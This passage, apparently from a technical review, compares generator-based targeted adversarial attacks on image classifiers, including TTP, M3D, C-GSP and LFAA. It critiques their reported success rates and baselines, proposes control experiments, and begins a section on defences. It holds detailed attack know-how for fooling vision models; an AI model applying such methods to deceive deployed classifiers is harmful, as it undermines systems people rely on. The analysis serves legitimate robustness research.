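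Naseer and colleagues tested the components by adding them one at a time. They used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a VGG-16 trained on pictures altered by style transfer as the victim. The main loss alone achieved more than double the success rate of GAP and CDA. Adding the filter raised the rate further, and adding the altered copies produced another large increase. The complete method did better after one pass through the training data than GAP and CDA did after 20.

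### A second discriminator

TTP compares only the surrogate's final outputs. Wang, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2023), argue that networks are more alike in their middle layers, but that a middle layer's response alone is not specific enough to trigger the target label. Their attack, TTAA, uses both middle-layer responses and final outputs.

It keeps TTP's main loss and adds a small network, the feature discriminator, which learns to tell the surrogate's middle-layer response to real target pictures from its response to altered ones. If $D(r)$ is the discriminator's estimate that a response $r$ comes from a real target picture, the two networks minimise

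$$L_D = -\log D(r_{\text{real}}) - \log\big(1 - D(r_{\text{altered}})\big), \qquad L_G = L_{\text{label}} - \log D(r_{\text{altered}})$$

The discriminator learns to tell the responses apart, while the generator learns to make that harder. The surrogate, which Wang, Yang and colleagues call the label discriminator, stays frozen. During training, TTAA also removes random squares of the perturbation, so the generator can't rely on one small area of the picture.

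Adding the feature discriminator raised targeted success substantially in all three pairings tested, and removing squares raised it further. In transfer from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, TTAA reached 89.0% targeted success and TTP 76.5%. These figures are averages over only three target labels, all of them animals (great grey owl, goose and French bulldog).

### M3D and its bound on the victim's error

TTP and TTAA add information about the target class. Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, address the difference between networks instead. They start from an upper bound on how often an attack fails on the victim:

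$$\mathcal{E}(h_b, f_t) \;\le\; \hat{\mathcal{E}}(h_s, f_t) \;+\; \sup_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \hat{\mathcal{E}}(h, h') \;+\; \Omega$$

$\mathcal{E}$ measures how much two classifiers disagree on the adversarial images, and the hats mark estimates from a finite sample. $h_b$ is the victim, $h_s$ the surrogate, and $f_t$ an imaginary classifier that gives every image the target label. $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of all classifiers that do well on the task, and $\Omega$ is a term that Zhao, Chu and colleagues treat as minor.

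The bound holds because, whenever the victim doesn't give the target label, either the surrogate doesn't give it either or the two classifiers disagree. The victim's failure rate is therefore at most the surrogate's failure rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. The attacker can't measure that rate without the victim, but the rate can't exceed the largest disagreement between any two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$. If the surrogate misses the target on 5% of images and no two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree on more than 30%, the victim misses it on at most 35%, plus $\Omega$.

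Most of a typical attack's transfer failures come from disagreement between the two networks. TTP's results for VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 imply that the networks disagreed on at least 53% of the images. The surrogate missed the target on only 1.5%, so raising the attack's success rate on the surrogate could hardly improve transfer.

M3D therefore trains the generator against two surrogates, $D_1$ and $D_2$, and retrains them along the way. In one step, the surrogates change to disagree as much as possible about the generator's pictures while still classifying ordinary photographs correctly. In the next, the generator changes to make both give the target label and to reduce their disagreement. If $L_a$ is the cross-entropy for the target label on both surrogates, $L_d$ their disagreement and $L_c$ their loss on ordinary photographs, the steps are

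$$\min_{D_1, D_2}\; L_c - L_d \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_G\; L_a + L_d$$

A frozen surrogate keeps the same quirks throughout training, so the generator can learn patterns that work only because of them. Such patterns should stop working if the surrogates change during training.

The bound suggests what an attacker should try to reduce, but it doesn't guarantee that M3D transfers. Its second term is a maximum over all accurate classifiers, including any that resist the attack, so it could be close to 100%. M3D estimates this maximum with two networks that start from ordinary pretrained weights, and the true value may be much higher. The argument also requires a measure of disagreement that satisfies the triangle inequality, such as the share of images given different labels, but the attack trains partly with cross-entropy, which doesn't satisfy it.

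### Generators for more than one label

GAP, CDA, TTP, TTAA and M3D need a separate generator for every target label, or 1,000 for all of ImageNet. Yang and colleagues avoid this with C-GSP, in which the label is a second input. A small network turns the label $c$ into a list of numbers, and the generator combines these with its internal response to the photograph. Each training step draws random photographs and random labels, and minimises

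$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,c}\big[J(x + G_\theta(x, c),\; c)\big]$$

With a smaller set of labels, one such generator had an average success rate of 51.1% on six ordinary networks, 6.0 points more than separate CDA generators. Success falls as the number of labels grows, so Yang and colleagues divide ImageNet's 1,000 labels among 10 to 20 generators. Each generator gets labels that are unlike one another, because similar labels interfere with each other during training. The average success rate for all 1,000 labels is 29.1%.

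A generator with labels as inputs can't handle a label that was absent from its training. *Any Target Can be Offense*, by Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), replaces the label with a photograph of the target. Their generator, GAKer, receives the response $\phi(x_t)$ of a frozen classifier's second-to-last layer to that photograph and adds a processed version of it to several of its own layers. Writing $d$ for one minus the cosine similarity, the loss is

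$$d\big(\phi(x^*),\, \phi(x_t)\big) + 0.5\; d\big(\phi(x^* - x),\, \phi(x_t)\big)$$

The first term makes the altered picture resemble the target to the surrogate, and the second does the same for the perturbation alone.

Sun and colleagues trained GAKer on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it on those classes and the other 800. The table shows the results for the training classes and the unseen classes, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

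| Network | Classes used in training | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 itself | 96.6% | 41.7% |
| VGG-19 | 82.2% | 26.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 82.0% | 23.8% |
| Inception v3 | 34.3% | 5.9% |

C-GSP scored at most 0.15% on unseen classes, about what one would expect from chance. GAKer therefore learns something general about turning a photograph's features into a perturbation, although much of its success still depends on having trained on the class. (The paper's text gives 41.69% as the transfer rate to VGG-19, but its results table shows that this is the rate on ResNet-50 itself.)

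Training on more varied classes might narrow the gap in success between seen and unseen classes. GAKer did badly on unseen classes when trained on only 10 or 50 classes, but with 500 its success rate on them reached 49.5% on ResNet-50. Choosing training classes with very different features also worked better than choosing them at random. More images per class didn't always help, and training on 325 clear images per class worked better than using all 1,300.

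Li, Ma and Jiang (2025), in *AIM*, also give the generator a picture of the target, but still train a separate generator for each label. The guiding picture changes the generator's internal response $h$ at several layers:

$$h' = (1 + \alpha)\,h + \beta$$

Small trainable filters compute $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from a resized copy of the guiding picture. The copy keeps the picture's layout, so the generator receives information about where the target's parts are and what they look like. The loss moves the altered picture's logits and middle-layer response toward those of the guiding picture and away from those of the original photograph.

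With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, AIM averaged 61.5% on ten networks, including ResNet-152 itself, and TTP averaged 42.6%. AIM reached only 16.5% with the logit loss alone and 42.1% with the middle-layer loss alone, so its lead over TTP depends on combining them. Li, Ma and Jiang don't test the same two losses in a generator without a guiding picture, so their results don't show how much the picture itself contributes. The choice of picture does matter, though, because replacing random guiding pictures with carefully chosen ones raised the average for the great grey owl from 57.2% to 65.1%.

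### Training costs and speed

The designs differ considerably in how many generators an attacker must train and what they need to know about the target.

| Design | Information about the target | Labels per generator |
|---|---|---|
| GAP, CDA, M3D | Label only | 1 |
| TTP, TTAA | 1,300 photographs during training | 1 |
| C-GSP | Label, as an input | 50 to 100 |
| GAKer | One photograph, as an input | Any, but much less reliable for unseen labels |
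| AIM | One photograph, as an input | 1 |

TTP trains on 50,000 photographs and goes through the full set 20 times (20 epochs). It also uses an altered copy of each photograph, so training for one label takes about 2 million passes through the surrogate. An iterative attack with 300 steps needs 300 passes per image, so it would reach 2 million passes after about 6,700 images. The true number of images is higher, because this estimate leaves out the computation needed to run and train the generator itself. TTAA also trains on 50,000 photographs, but for 60 epochs, while AIM needs only one epoch.

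A generator would therefore save a lot of computation for an attacker who wants to make millions of images look like one class. But an attacker who wants a single image for each of 1,000 labels would need about 300,000 passes with iterative attacks, compared with 2 billion to train 1,000 TTP generators.

Once trained, generators are much faster than iterative attacks. Li, Ma and Jiang measured 3.0 milliseconds per image for CDA, 7.8 for CDA with the guiding-picture module and 543.5 for PGD. Yang and colleagues also report a speed-up of more than ten times over iterative attacks.

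### Do generators beat iterative attacks?

Naseer and colleagues conclude that generators are far superior to attacks that optimise each image separately, but this depends on the comparison. The table below gives TTP's success rate on DenseNet-121 in three papers, alongside that of the best iterative attack each paper tested.

| Tested by | TTP, from ResNet-50 | Best iterative, from ResNet-50 | TTP, from VGG-19 | Best iterative, from VGG-19 |
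|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naseer and colleagues | 84.4% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 6.0% |
| Wang, Yang and colleagues | 78.6% | 84.7% | 41.2% | 87.7% |
| Sun and colleagues | 79.0% | 81.2% | 48.8% | 26.1% |

TTP's results are similar in all three papers, but the best iterative attack's result ranges from 48.3% to 84.7% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and from 6.0% to 87.7% with VGG-19. Naseer and colleagues' strongest iterative attack was FDA$^N$, which works on several of the surrogate's layers and needs an extra classifier for each target label. Sun and colleagues used self-universality with the Logit attack's loss and 300 steps. The best iterative attack in the TTAA paper was DRA, which first adjusts the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images.

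These comparisons aren't exact, since the papers use different target labels. Naseer and colleagues also used a VGG-19 with batch normalisation, and their figures in the table come from photographs of only ten classes. Sun and colleagues tested TTP on ten labels and self-universality on 200. But these details alone probably don't explain differences of 36 and 82 points between iterative baselines.

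TTAA usually beats DRA, but DRA does better in 4 of the 18 transfer tests. DRA reaches 75.0% from VGG-19 to SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, while TTAA reaches only 31.7%. Li, Ma and Jiang compare AIM only with two weak iterative attacks, PGD and one that uses random resizing, so their results give little evidence of how AIM would do against the best iterative attacks.

The number of surrogates can also change which approach does better. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate and photographs from all of ImageNet's classes, TTP reaches 81.6% on DenseNet-121, while Zhao, Liu and Larson report 75.9% for the Logit attack with ten target labels. With four ResNets as surrogates, TTP reaches 94.4% and the Logit attack reaches 99.4%.

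Generators seem to have a clearer advantage when the victim is very different from the surrogate. In Sun and colleagues' tests with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, GAKer and self-universality are almost tied on ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121. On Inception v3, GAKer reaches 34.3% and self-universality 15.0%, and on DeiT, a vision transformer, they reach 50.3% and 21.8%. This fits the idea that training on many pictures produces patterns other networks recognise, although the two attacks also use different losses.

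The 2026 benchmark includes three generators. The table gives their averages over all 13 models and over the seven ordinary victims only, calculated as for the iterative attacks.

| Generator | All 13 models | Seven ordinary victims | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3D | 46.8% | 61.9% | 88.5% | 89.2% |
| TTP | 29.9% | 36.6% | 71.1% | 71.8% |
| AIM | 23.2% | 28.7% | 69.4% | 51.6% |

On the ordinary victims, M3D does better than Everywhere (54.0%) but worse than L2T (77.6%). TTP and AIM do worse than both. The results therefore don't support a general claim that either generators or iterative attacks are better.

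AIM also scores below TTP here, the reverse of the result in its own paper. Li, Ma and Jiang used different surrogates, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169, which may explain some of the difference.

TTP's 71.1% on ResNet-50 is also surprising, because it reached 97.0% on that network in its original tests. The benchmark may have used newer ResNet-50 weights than those the generator trained against, in which case even the ResNet-50 column measures transfer.

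The choice of target labels could matter too. The benchmark supplies a target label for each photograph, and training a separate generator for each label would take a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues don't say which labels they used for the generators. If they used only a few, the generators and the iterative attacks were tested on different tasks. Wang and colleagues also warn that comparisons between categories of attack can mislead, partly because an attacker can combine methods from several categories.

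### Frequency in newer generators

Most newer generators that select frequencies produce untargeted attacks, which succeed if the classifier gives any wrong label. Wang and colleagues list two of these generators, FAP and GE-AdvGAN, as untargeted. FACL-Attack (2024), which trains its generator on images with altered frequencies, is also untargeted. AIM was tested on targeted attacks, but it uses the content of a guiding image instead of selecting frequencies.

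*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) uses the autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion without training it to attack. The autoencoder compresses a picture into a shorter code and reconstructs the picture from that code, which the attacker optimises separately for each image. The resulting perturbations are concentrated in low frequencies, and the paper gives this as a reason the method improves transfer between architectures. But the concentration alone is not evidence that low frequencies help produce a chosen label, because the decoder learned to produce natural-looking pictures and may favour low frequencies whether or not they help the attack.

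The targeted generators select frequencies only by smoothing. M3D uses the same kind of fixed filter as TTP, and C-GSP has an adaptive Gaussian filter intended for adversarially trained victim classifiers. In TTP's component tests, the filter helped, but less than the loss and the altered copies of the training images.

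## What happens when the perturbation is added to the low-frequency component?

The Low-Frequency Adversarial Attack (LFAA), by Wang, Shi and Wang, adds a generator's output to a blurred copy of a photograph instead of to the photograph itself. This removes some of the photograph's fine detail as well as adding the generator's pattern. In their tests, LFAA transferred better than C-GSP, whose generator it uses, in 14 of 15 pairings of surrogate and victim. The blurring may explain some of that lead, but they don't report testing the same generator without it. Despite the attack's name, its perturbation isn't confined to low frequencies.

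### The reasoning behind LFAA

Wang, Shi and Wang argue that the perturbations in earlier targeted attacks usually contain no information from pictures of the target class and so overfit the surrogate. They want to change both the photograph's texture, which they associate with high frequencies, and its shape, which they associate with low ones.

Replacing the low frequencies with those of a target picture could easily exceed the budget, since the sky in one photograph may be 100 levels brighter than the grass in another. They consider high frequencies small enough to replace entirely. But when they tried this with the fine detail of one bull mastiff photograph, few images got the target label. They therefore train a generator to supply the target's texture and to disturb the low frequencies as well:

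$$x^* = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(G_\theta(x, c) + W * x\big)$$

$G_\theta(x,c)$ is the generator's output for photograph $x$ and target label $c$, and $W * x$ is the blurred photograph. The filter $W$ is the 17-by-17 Gaussian grid from the first section, with $\sigma = 4$. Training lowers the surrogate's cross-entropy loss for the target label, averaged over photographs and labels:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,c}\Big[J\big(\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}(G_\theta(x, c) + W * x),\; c\big)\Big]$$

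Wang, Shi and Wang trained on 10,000 random ImageNet photographs with the usual perturbation budget of 16 and tested on 1,000 validation photographs from 1,000 classes.

The formula is close to the one Zhang and colleagues used with their drawn circles, but LFAA replaces the drawing with a generator and doesn't remove the low frequencies from the pattern. Zhang and colleagues had suggested using texture from the target class to design patterns for targeted attacks.

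This reasoning supports generators in general more than it supports LFAA over C-GSP. LFAA adds the filter, but both methods train a generator with cross-entropy, and Wang, Shi and Wang say both produce structured, repeating patterns that contain information about the target.

### What the formula does to each pixel

Let $H = x - W * x$ be the photograph's high-frequency component. The blurred copy is then $x - H$, so the formula adds $G$ to the photograph and subtracts $H$:

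$$G + W * x = x + (G - H)$$

Clipping limits the difference from the original to the budget. Apart from the limits of 0 and 255 on pixel values, the change to the image is therefore

$$x^* - x = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}(G - H)$$

In the five-pixel row from the first section, the centre pixel had a value of 140 and a high-frequency part of +20. The table shows what happens to this pixel for different generator outputs.

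| Generator output $G$ | $G - H$ | Change after clipping | Final pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | −16 | 124 |
| +10 | −10 | −10 | 130 |
| +20 | 0 | 0 | 140 |
| +30 | +10 | +10 | 150 |
| +40 | +20 | +16 | 156 |

When the generator outputs zero, LFAA blurs the photograph as far as the budget allows. To leave a pixel unchanged, the generator has to output exactly the detail the filter removed.

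A budget of 16 can erase faint texture but not strong outlines. At a sharp edge between areas with pixel values of 50 and 200, the bright pixels closest to the edge have a high-frequency part of about 68 under the 17-by-17 filter, so a change of 16 removes less than a quarter of it. The premise that an attack can replace all of a photograph's high frequencies is therefore wrong at the sharpest edges.

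Strong detail also distorts the generator's pattern. In a smooth area, where $H$ is zero, outputs of −10 and +10 change pixels by those amounts, a difference of 20 levels. Where $H$ is +20, the same outputs change pixels by −16 and −10, a difference of only 6. A regular pattern would therefore be clear on a plain wall but partly lost in fur or gravel, unless the generator learned to compensate.

The filter may also darken the picture, since Wang, Shi and Wang don't mention rescaling its weights to add up to one. Without rescaling, a uniform area with a value of 200 becomes about 187, so LFAA would start by darkening that area by about 13 levels, even though it has no detail to remove.

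The "low-frequency" in LFAA's name describes the image component to which LFAA adds its perturbation. The formula doesn't restrict the perturbation itself to low frequencies. The part that comes from the filter, $-H$, consists mostly of high frequencies, and no filter smooths $G$, whereas TTP blurs its generator's output. Wang, Shi and Wang also show an LFAA image for which a classifier assigns the target label to the high-frequency part alone, which they take as a sign that this part contains the target information.

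### Could C-GSP learn the same perturbation?

C-GSP changes each pixel by $16\tanh(u)$, where $u$ is its generator's raw output. It can match LFAA's change of +10 with $u \approx 0.73$ and come within a tenth of a level of −16 with $u = -3$. LFAA can produce any change $d$ within the budget if its generator outputs $H + d$, where the detail $H$ depends only on the photograph, which both generators receive. In principle, then, the two methods can produce practically the same perturbations.

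This assumes that LFAA's generator can output values larger than 16. Wang, Shi and Wang say they use the C-GSP architecture, but not whether they keep its limit on the output. If they do, an output of +30 is impossible, and LFAA can make fewer changes than C-GSP can.

| High-frequency part $H$ | Possible change, no limit on $G$ | Possible change, $G$ between −16 and 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −16 to +16 | −16 to +16 |
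| +10 | −16 to +16 | −16 to +6 |
| +20 | −16 to +16 | −16 to −4 |
| +40 | −16 to +16 | −16 only |

With the limit, LFAA would always weaken strong detail, whatever the generator had learned, but without it the generator could restore all the detail. Neither version can produce perturbations that C-GSP can't, so any advantage must come from how the generator trains or from a useful restriction on the perturbations it can produce.

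LFAA may start training from a better position than C-GSP, but only if successful targeted perturbations tend to erase fine detail. If a generator's first outputs are close to zero, C-GSP starts with nearly unaltered photographs and LFAA with blurred ones. LFAA therefore erases the detail without any learning, while C-GSP would have to learn to reproduce it with the opposite sign at every pixel. This may be difficult because, as Yang and colleagues describe it, the generator shrinks its internal picture and later enlarges it, which can lose exact positions. LFAA's generator faces the same difficulty if it needs to restore the detail.

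There is some evidence that removing the photograph's high-frequency component helps the attack. Zhang and colleagues tested patterns of circles in six arrangements on ten networks, with and without blurring the photograph first. Blurring raised the error rate in all 60 comparisons, by an average of 3.4 to 5.9 percentage points depending on the arrangement. This effect is plausible, since ordinary classifiers use fine detail to recognise the true class. But the test used fixed patterns and counted any wrong label as a success, and the gains were much smaller than most of LFAA's average leads over C-GSP.

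LFAA's starting point also gives the generator less gradient to learn from where the detail is strongest. At a pixel with $H = +20$ and $G = 0$, the unclipped change of −20 is already outside the budget, so the pixel contributes no gradient. C-GSP's tanh function avoids this problem. LFAA's generator can still learn from other pixels because it applies the same weights across the picture.

### Results on ordinary classifiers

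Wang, Shi and Wang trained generators against ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-19 with batch normalisation. They also attacked three Inception networks, including Inception-ResNet v2, which adds shortcut connections to the Inception design. The table gives targeted success rates on networks other than the surrogate, with averages calculated from the individual results.

| Victim | ResNet-50: C-GSP | ResNet-50: LFAA | DenseNet-121: C-GSP | DenseNet-121: LFAA | VGG-19: C-GSP | VGG-19: LFAA |
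|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | – | 51.7% | 72.9% | 19.7% | 29.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 55.2% | 80.1% | – | – | 22.6% | 29.3% |
| VGG-19 | 36.2% | 66.6% | 33.6% | 48.7% | – | – |
| Inception v3 | 29.9% | 38.9% | 29.6% | 33.2% | 8.2% | 11.2% |
| Inception v4 | 24.3% | 33.8% | 17.9% | 39.2% | 11.7% | 7.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 11.5% | 15.2% | 12.1% | 26.0% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Average | 31.4% | 46.9% | 29.0% | 44.0% | 12.7% | 15.9% |

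LFAA leads by an average of 15.5 percentage points when the source model is ResNet-50, 15.0 when it is DenseNet-121 and 3.2 when it is VGG-19. The 3.2% to 15.5% improvement reported in the paper's abstract comes from these averages.

On the surrogates, LFAA's success rates were 93.7% to 95.8%, only 1.7 to 3.4 points above C-GSP's. But LFAA fooled other networks much more often than C-GSP did, so whatever gives it the lead mainly improves transfer.

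The size of LFAA's lead depends on the victim. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the lead was 25 points on DenseNet-121 and 30 on VGG-19, but only 4 to 10 on the Inception networks. When attacks were transferred from VGG-19 to Inception v4, LFAA did worse than C-GSP (7.7% against 11.7%). If blurring removes detail that all these networks use, the benefit should be more even. The lead may depend on how the filter interacts with the surrogate's own features.

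LFAA's lead over C-GSP also varies within model families. When Wang, Shi and Wang used ResNet-50 as the surrogate to attack other ResNets, LFAA beat C-GSP by 18.7 to 28.1 points. When they used VGG-19 to attack other VGG networks, it led by 5.5 to 34.4 points. LFAA can therefore improve transfer between VGG networks a lot, even though it adds little when VGG-19 is used to attack other families.

### One hundred target labels

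The results in the table come from only four randomly chosen target labels, apparently with a separate generator for each. A second test used 100 labels, which Wang, Shi and Wang divided into two groups of 50 dissimilar labels. They trained one generator per group against DenseNet-121 and gave each test photograph a random target from the 100.

| Victim | Logit attack | C-GSP | LFAA |
|---|---|---|---|
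| ResNet-50 | 5.8% | 18.0% | 39.8% |
| VGG-19 | 3.6% | 16.3% | 31.0% |
| Inception v3 | 1.8% | 5.2% | 18.0% |
| Inception v4 | 1.6% | 3.6% | 10.9% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 2.7% | 2.8% | 9.2% |
| Average | 3.1% | 9.2% | 21.8% |

LFAA's average success rate was more than double C-GSP's. LFAA's rate was about half of what it had been with four labels and the same surrogate, while C-GSP's was about a third of its earlier rate. LFAA's success rate may therefore fall less when a generator has to learn many labels at once.

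This is better evidence than the four-label test because the lead over C-GSP probably varies from label to label. If the standard deviation were 15 points, the standard error would be 7.5 points for an average over four labels and about 1.5 points for an average over 100. The actual variation is unknown because Wang, Shi and Wang give no results for individual labels.

### The width of the filter

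Wang, Shi and Wang varied only the width of the Gaussian filter, set by $k$ (equal to $\sigma$). With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, success on VGG-19 and Inception v3 fell considerably when $k$ rose above 5. With $k$ at 3 or less, success on ResNet-50 was unsatisfactory. They chose $k = 4$ because it gave the highest average success over six networks, although it did poorly on some of them.

A wider filter assigns more of the photograph to $H$. The filter halves the contrast of stripes that repeat every 16 pixels at $k = 3$, and of stripes that repeat every 27 pixels at $k = 5$. As $k$ grows, LFAA starts from a picture with less of its original structure, and more pixels reach the limit of the budget before the generator adds anything. That could explain why very wide filters weaken the attack, but the best width evidently also depends on the victim model.

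The test shows that the filter's width affects how well LFAA works, but it doesn't show that LFAA needs a filter. The Gaussian formula divides by $\sigma^2$, so it is undefined at $k = 0$, and even $k = 1$ blurs the picture slightly. Testing LFAA without the filter would require a separate run, which Wang, Shi and Wang do not report.

They also chose the filter's width using the networks on which they report their main results. An attacker who can't query the victim could not do this. It may have inflated LFAA's success rates a little, but the effect is probably small compared with its 15-point lead, because they used one width for all victims.

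### How strong were the competing attacks?

Wang, Shi and Wang conclude that LFAA does much better than the state of the art, but this conclusion depends on competing attacks that seem unusually weak in their tests. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, they report a success rate of 9.8% for the Logit attack, the best iterative attack in their comparison. On the same pair, Weng and colleagues got 71.8%, and still got 31.4% when they stopped after 20 steps. Even the older cross-entropy loss, with momentum and random resizing, reached 44.9% in the comparison by Zeng and colleagues.

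The Logit attack also did worse than usual in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, but it still reached 19.4% from ResNet-50 to Inception v3, compared with 1.5% in the LFAA tests. The cause of the low LFAA figure is unclear, because Wang, Shi and Wang say they followed each method's original settings, which should mean 300 steps with random resizing. Yang and colleagues also reported a low figure, 12.4% from ResNet-152 to DenseNet-201.

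LFAA's 80.1% is still higher than the 71.8% that Weng and colleagues measured for the Logit attack, but lower than the roughly 90% of newer iterative methods. These comparisons are rough because the photographs and targets differ. The data support a modest lead over a well-run Logit attack on this pair, not the 70-point lead in the LFAA tests.

The comparison also leaves out the earlier generators TTP and M3D. In the three papers compared in the last section, TTP reached 79% to 84% when transferring from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, about the same as LFAA. It reached 41% to 49% from VGG-19 to DenseNet-121, well above LFAA's 29.3%.

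The 100-label results also appear to contain copying errors. MI-FGSM and Po+Trip have identical success rates on all five victims (2.5%, 1.5%, 0.9%, 1.3% and 2.0%). TIM, an attack that smooths the gradient, has the same five success rates as in the four-label test, although the targets were different. The version Wang, Shi and Wang published in the ECAI 2023 proceedings has the same duplicates. The errors don't directly affect the comparison between LFAA and C-GSP, but they make the baseline figures less reliable.

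### Was C-GSP at its best?

The lead over C-GSP is the most relevant result for judging the filter, because the two designs are so similar. But C-GSP may be capable of better results than it got here. It averaged 29.1% when Yang and colleagues tested it on all 1,000 labels, but only 9.2% in the 100-label test, although each generator had 50 labels in both tests.

The different victims and surrogates don't obviously explain the gap. Yang and colleagues used Inception v3, which is usually a worse surrogate than DenseNet-121, and still reached 26.6% on VGG-16 and 25.0% on ResNet-152. In the LFAA tests, C-GSP reached 16.3% on VGG-19 and 18.0% on ResNet-50. The results on Inception v4 are less informative because it resembles Inception v3.

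Training could account for some of the difference. Yang and colleagues trained C-GSP on ImageNet or MS-COCO, another large photograph collection, with a learning rate of 0.00002. Wang, Shi and Wang trained LFAA on only 10,000 photographs, with a learning rate of 0.0005, 25 times as high. If they trained C-GSP on the same 10,000 photographs at its original learning rate and stopped both at the same point, C-GSP may not have finished learning. But its 92% success on the surrogates in the four-label test suggests that at least those generators had learned most of what they needed.

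C-GSP can also smooth its perturbations with its own filter, but Wang, Shi and Wang don't say whether their versions of C-GSP and LFAA do this.

Smoothing the perturbations could matter a great deal. When Yang and colleagues smoothed CDA's perturbations after training, its average success on six ordinary networks fell from 45.1% to 22.6%. C-GSP probably loses less, since it trains with the smoothing and can adapt. But if C-GSP smoothed its perturbations and LFAA didn't, some of LFAA's lead would come from not smoothing rather than from the filter it adds.

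Tests by other groups could settle some of these doubts, but no such tests appear to exist. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues gives no results for LFAA.

### Isolating the filter's effect

The simplest useful experiment would remove the filter from LFAA and change nothing else. The unfiltered generator would produce

$$x^* = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(G_\theta(x, c) + x\big)$$

The control should have the same architecture, output limit, clipping, training photographs, learning rate and number of training steps as LFAA. The experimenter should train each version several times from different random weights, on at least 100 labels, and choose the filter width using networks other than the victims.

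If LFAA still scored about 15 points higher, the filter would be the reason. The experimenter could then switch the filter on and off at each stage to test whether it helps during training or only when making the final image.

| | Final image: no blurring | Final image: blurring |
|---|---|---|
| **Training without blurring** | Ordinary generator | Tests whether erasing detail helps an existing pattern |
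| **Training with blurring** | Tests whether training with the filter produced a better pattern | LFAA |

If blurring the final image helped an ordinary generator as much as it helps LFAA, the benefit would come from erasing the photograph's detail. If it helped little, the generator would have to train with the filter to benefit. The bottom-left combination is harder to interpret, because a generator trained on blurred pictures may have learned to put back some of the missing detail, and would then add detail that the picture already has.

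A control without a generator would show what blurring does by itself. The attacker would submit $\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}(W * x)$ and count how often the classifier returns a wrong label and how often it returns the target label. Blurring is unrelated to a randomly chosen target, so it should rarely produce that label. But it might cause many other errors, which could make it easier for a pattern to push the image towards the target.

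Longer training would test whether the filter helps by providing a better starting point. If the unfiltered generator caught up with LFAA after more steps, the filter would mainly save training time. If the gap remained, C-GSP's generator might be unable to learn the same perturbations in practice, even though its formula allows them.

The finished images could also show whether LFAA actually erases detail. One could compare the change $\delta = x^* - x$ with the photograph's high-frequency part:

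$$\beta = -\frac{\sum \delta H}{\sum H^2}$$

The sums run over all pixels. A $\beta$ of 1 means the attack removed an amount equal to the photograph's fine detail, and 0 means it removed none on balance. In the five-pixel row with $G = 0$, the changes are 0, +10, −16, +10 and 0, so $\beta = 520/600 \approx 0.87$. A value near 0.87 in LFAA's finished images would mean the generator had left most of the blurring in place. A value near 0 would mean it had learned to restore the detail, and any benefit of the filter came from its effect on training.

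## How well do these attacks work against defences, transformers and commercial systems?

Most targeted attacks fail almost completely against adversarial training, randomised smoothing and diffusion purification. They do much better against one well-known denoiser and some transformers, where the best attack produces the target label on more than 80% of images. There is less evidence about commercial systems, and most of it uses a looser definition of success than producing a specific label out of 1,000.

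### Five defences in the 2026 benchmark

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes five defences:

- Adversarial training trains the classifier on adversarial images, so that small perturbations change its output less.
- Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label.
- HGD puts a trained denoiser in front of a classifier. The denoiser learns to clean a picture so that the classifier responds to it internally as it would to the original.
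- NRP also cleans the picture with a trained network, but this network learns without class labels.
- Diffusion purification adds noise to the picture and then removes it with an image generator, in the hope that the perturbation disappears along with the noise.

The table shows targeted success rates. OPS is an untargeted design that applies random transformations and perturbations while it computes gradients.

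| Attack | Adversarial training | Smoothing | Diffusion purification | NRP | HGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 32.6% |
| Clean feature mixup | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 54.2% |
| Everywhere | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 56.3% |
| TTP | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 57.8% |
| M3D | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 3.5% | 80.2% |
| L2T | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 86.8% |
| OPS | 45.2% | 36.3% | 39.1% | 48.8% | 70.0% |

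Apart from OPS, none of these attacks gets past the first three defences more than 3% of the time. A success rate of 0.2% is two images out of 1,000, and assigning labels at random would succeed on about one.

The same defences are less effective when any wrong label counts as a success. Untargeted L2T images fool the classifier behind diffusion purification 42.1% of the time, compared with 2.9% for targeted L2T images. Purification seems to leave enough of the perturbation to cause errors, but too little to produce a chosen label. Some of those errors may come from the purification itself, since even the weak I-FGSM attack succeeds 8.7% of the time.

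The mathematical guarantee for randomised smoothing doesn't explain the results here, because it doesn't cover perturbations as large as the ones these attacks can use. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the most likely label has probability $p$ across the noisy copies, no perturbation shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change the output, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With pixel values from 0 to 1, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, that length is about 1.2, while a perturbation that uses the full budget of 16 on a 224 × 224 picture has a length of about 24. A better attack might therefore still succeed.

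The near-zero rates against adversarial training in the table come mostly from attacks that use ordinary surrogates. A robust classifier probably doesn't use many of the fragile features that these attacks change. The benchmark doesn't include targeted attacks made on a robust surrogate of the same kind, so its results don't show how well those would work.

### Why HGD does so much worse

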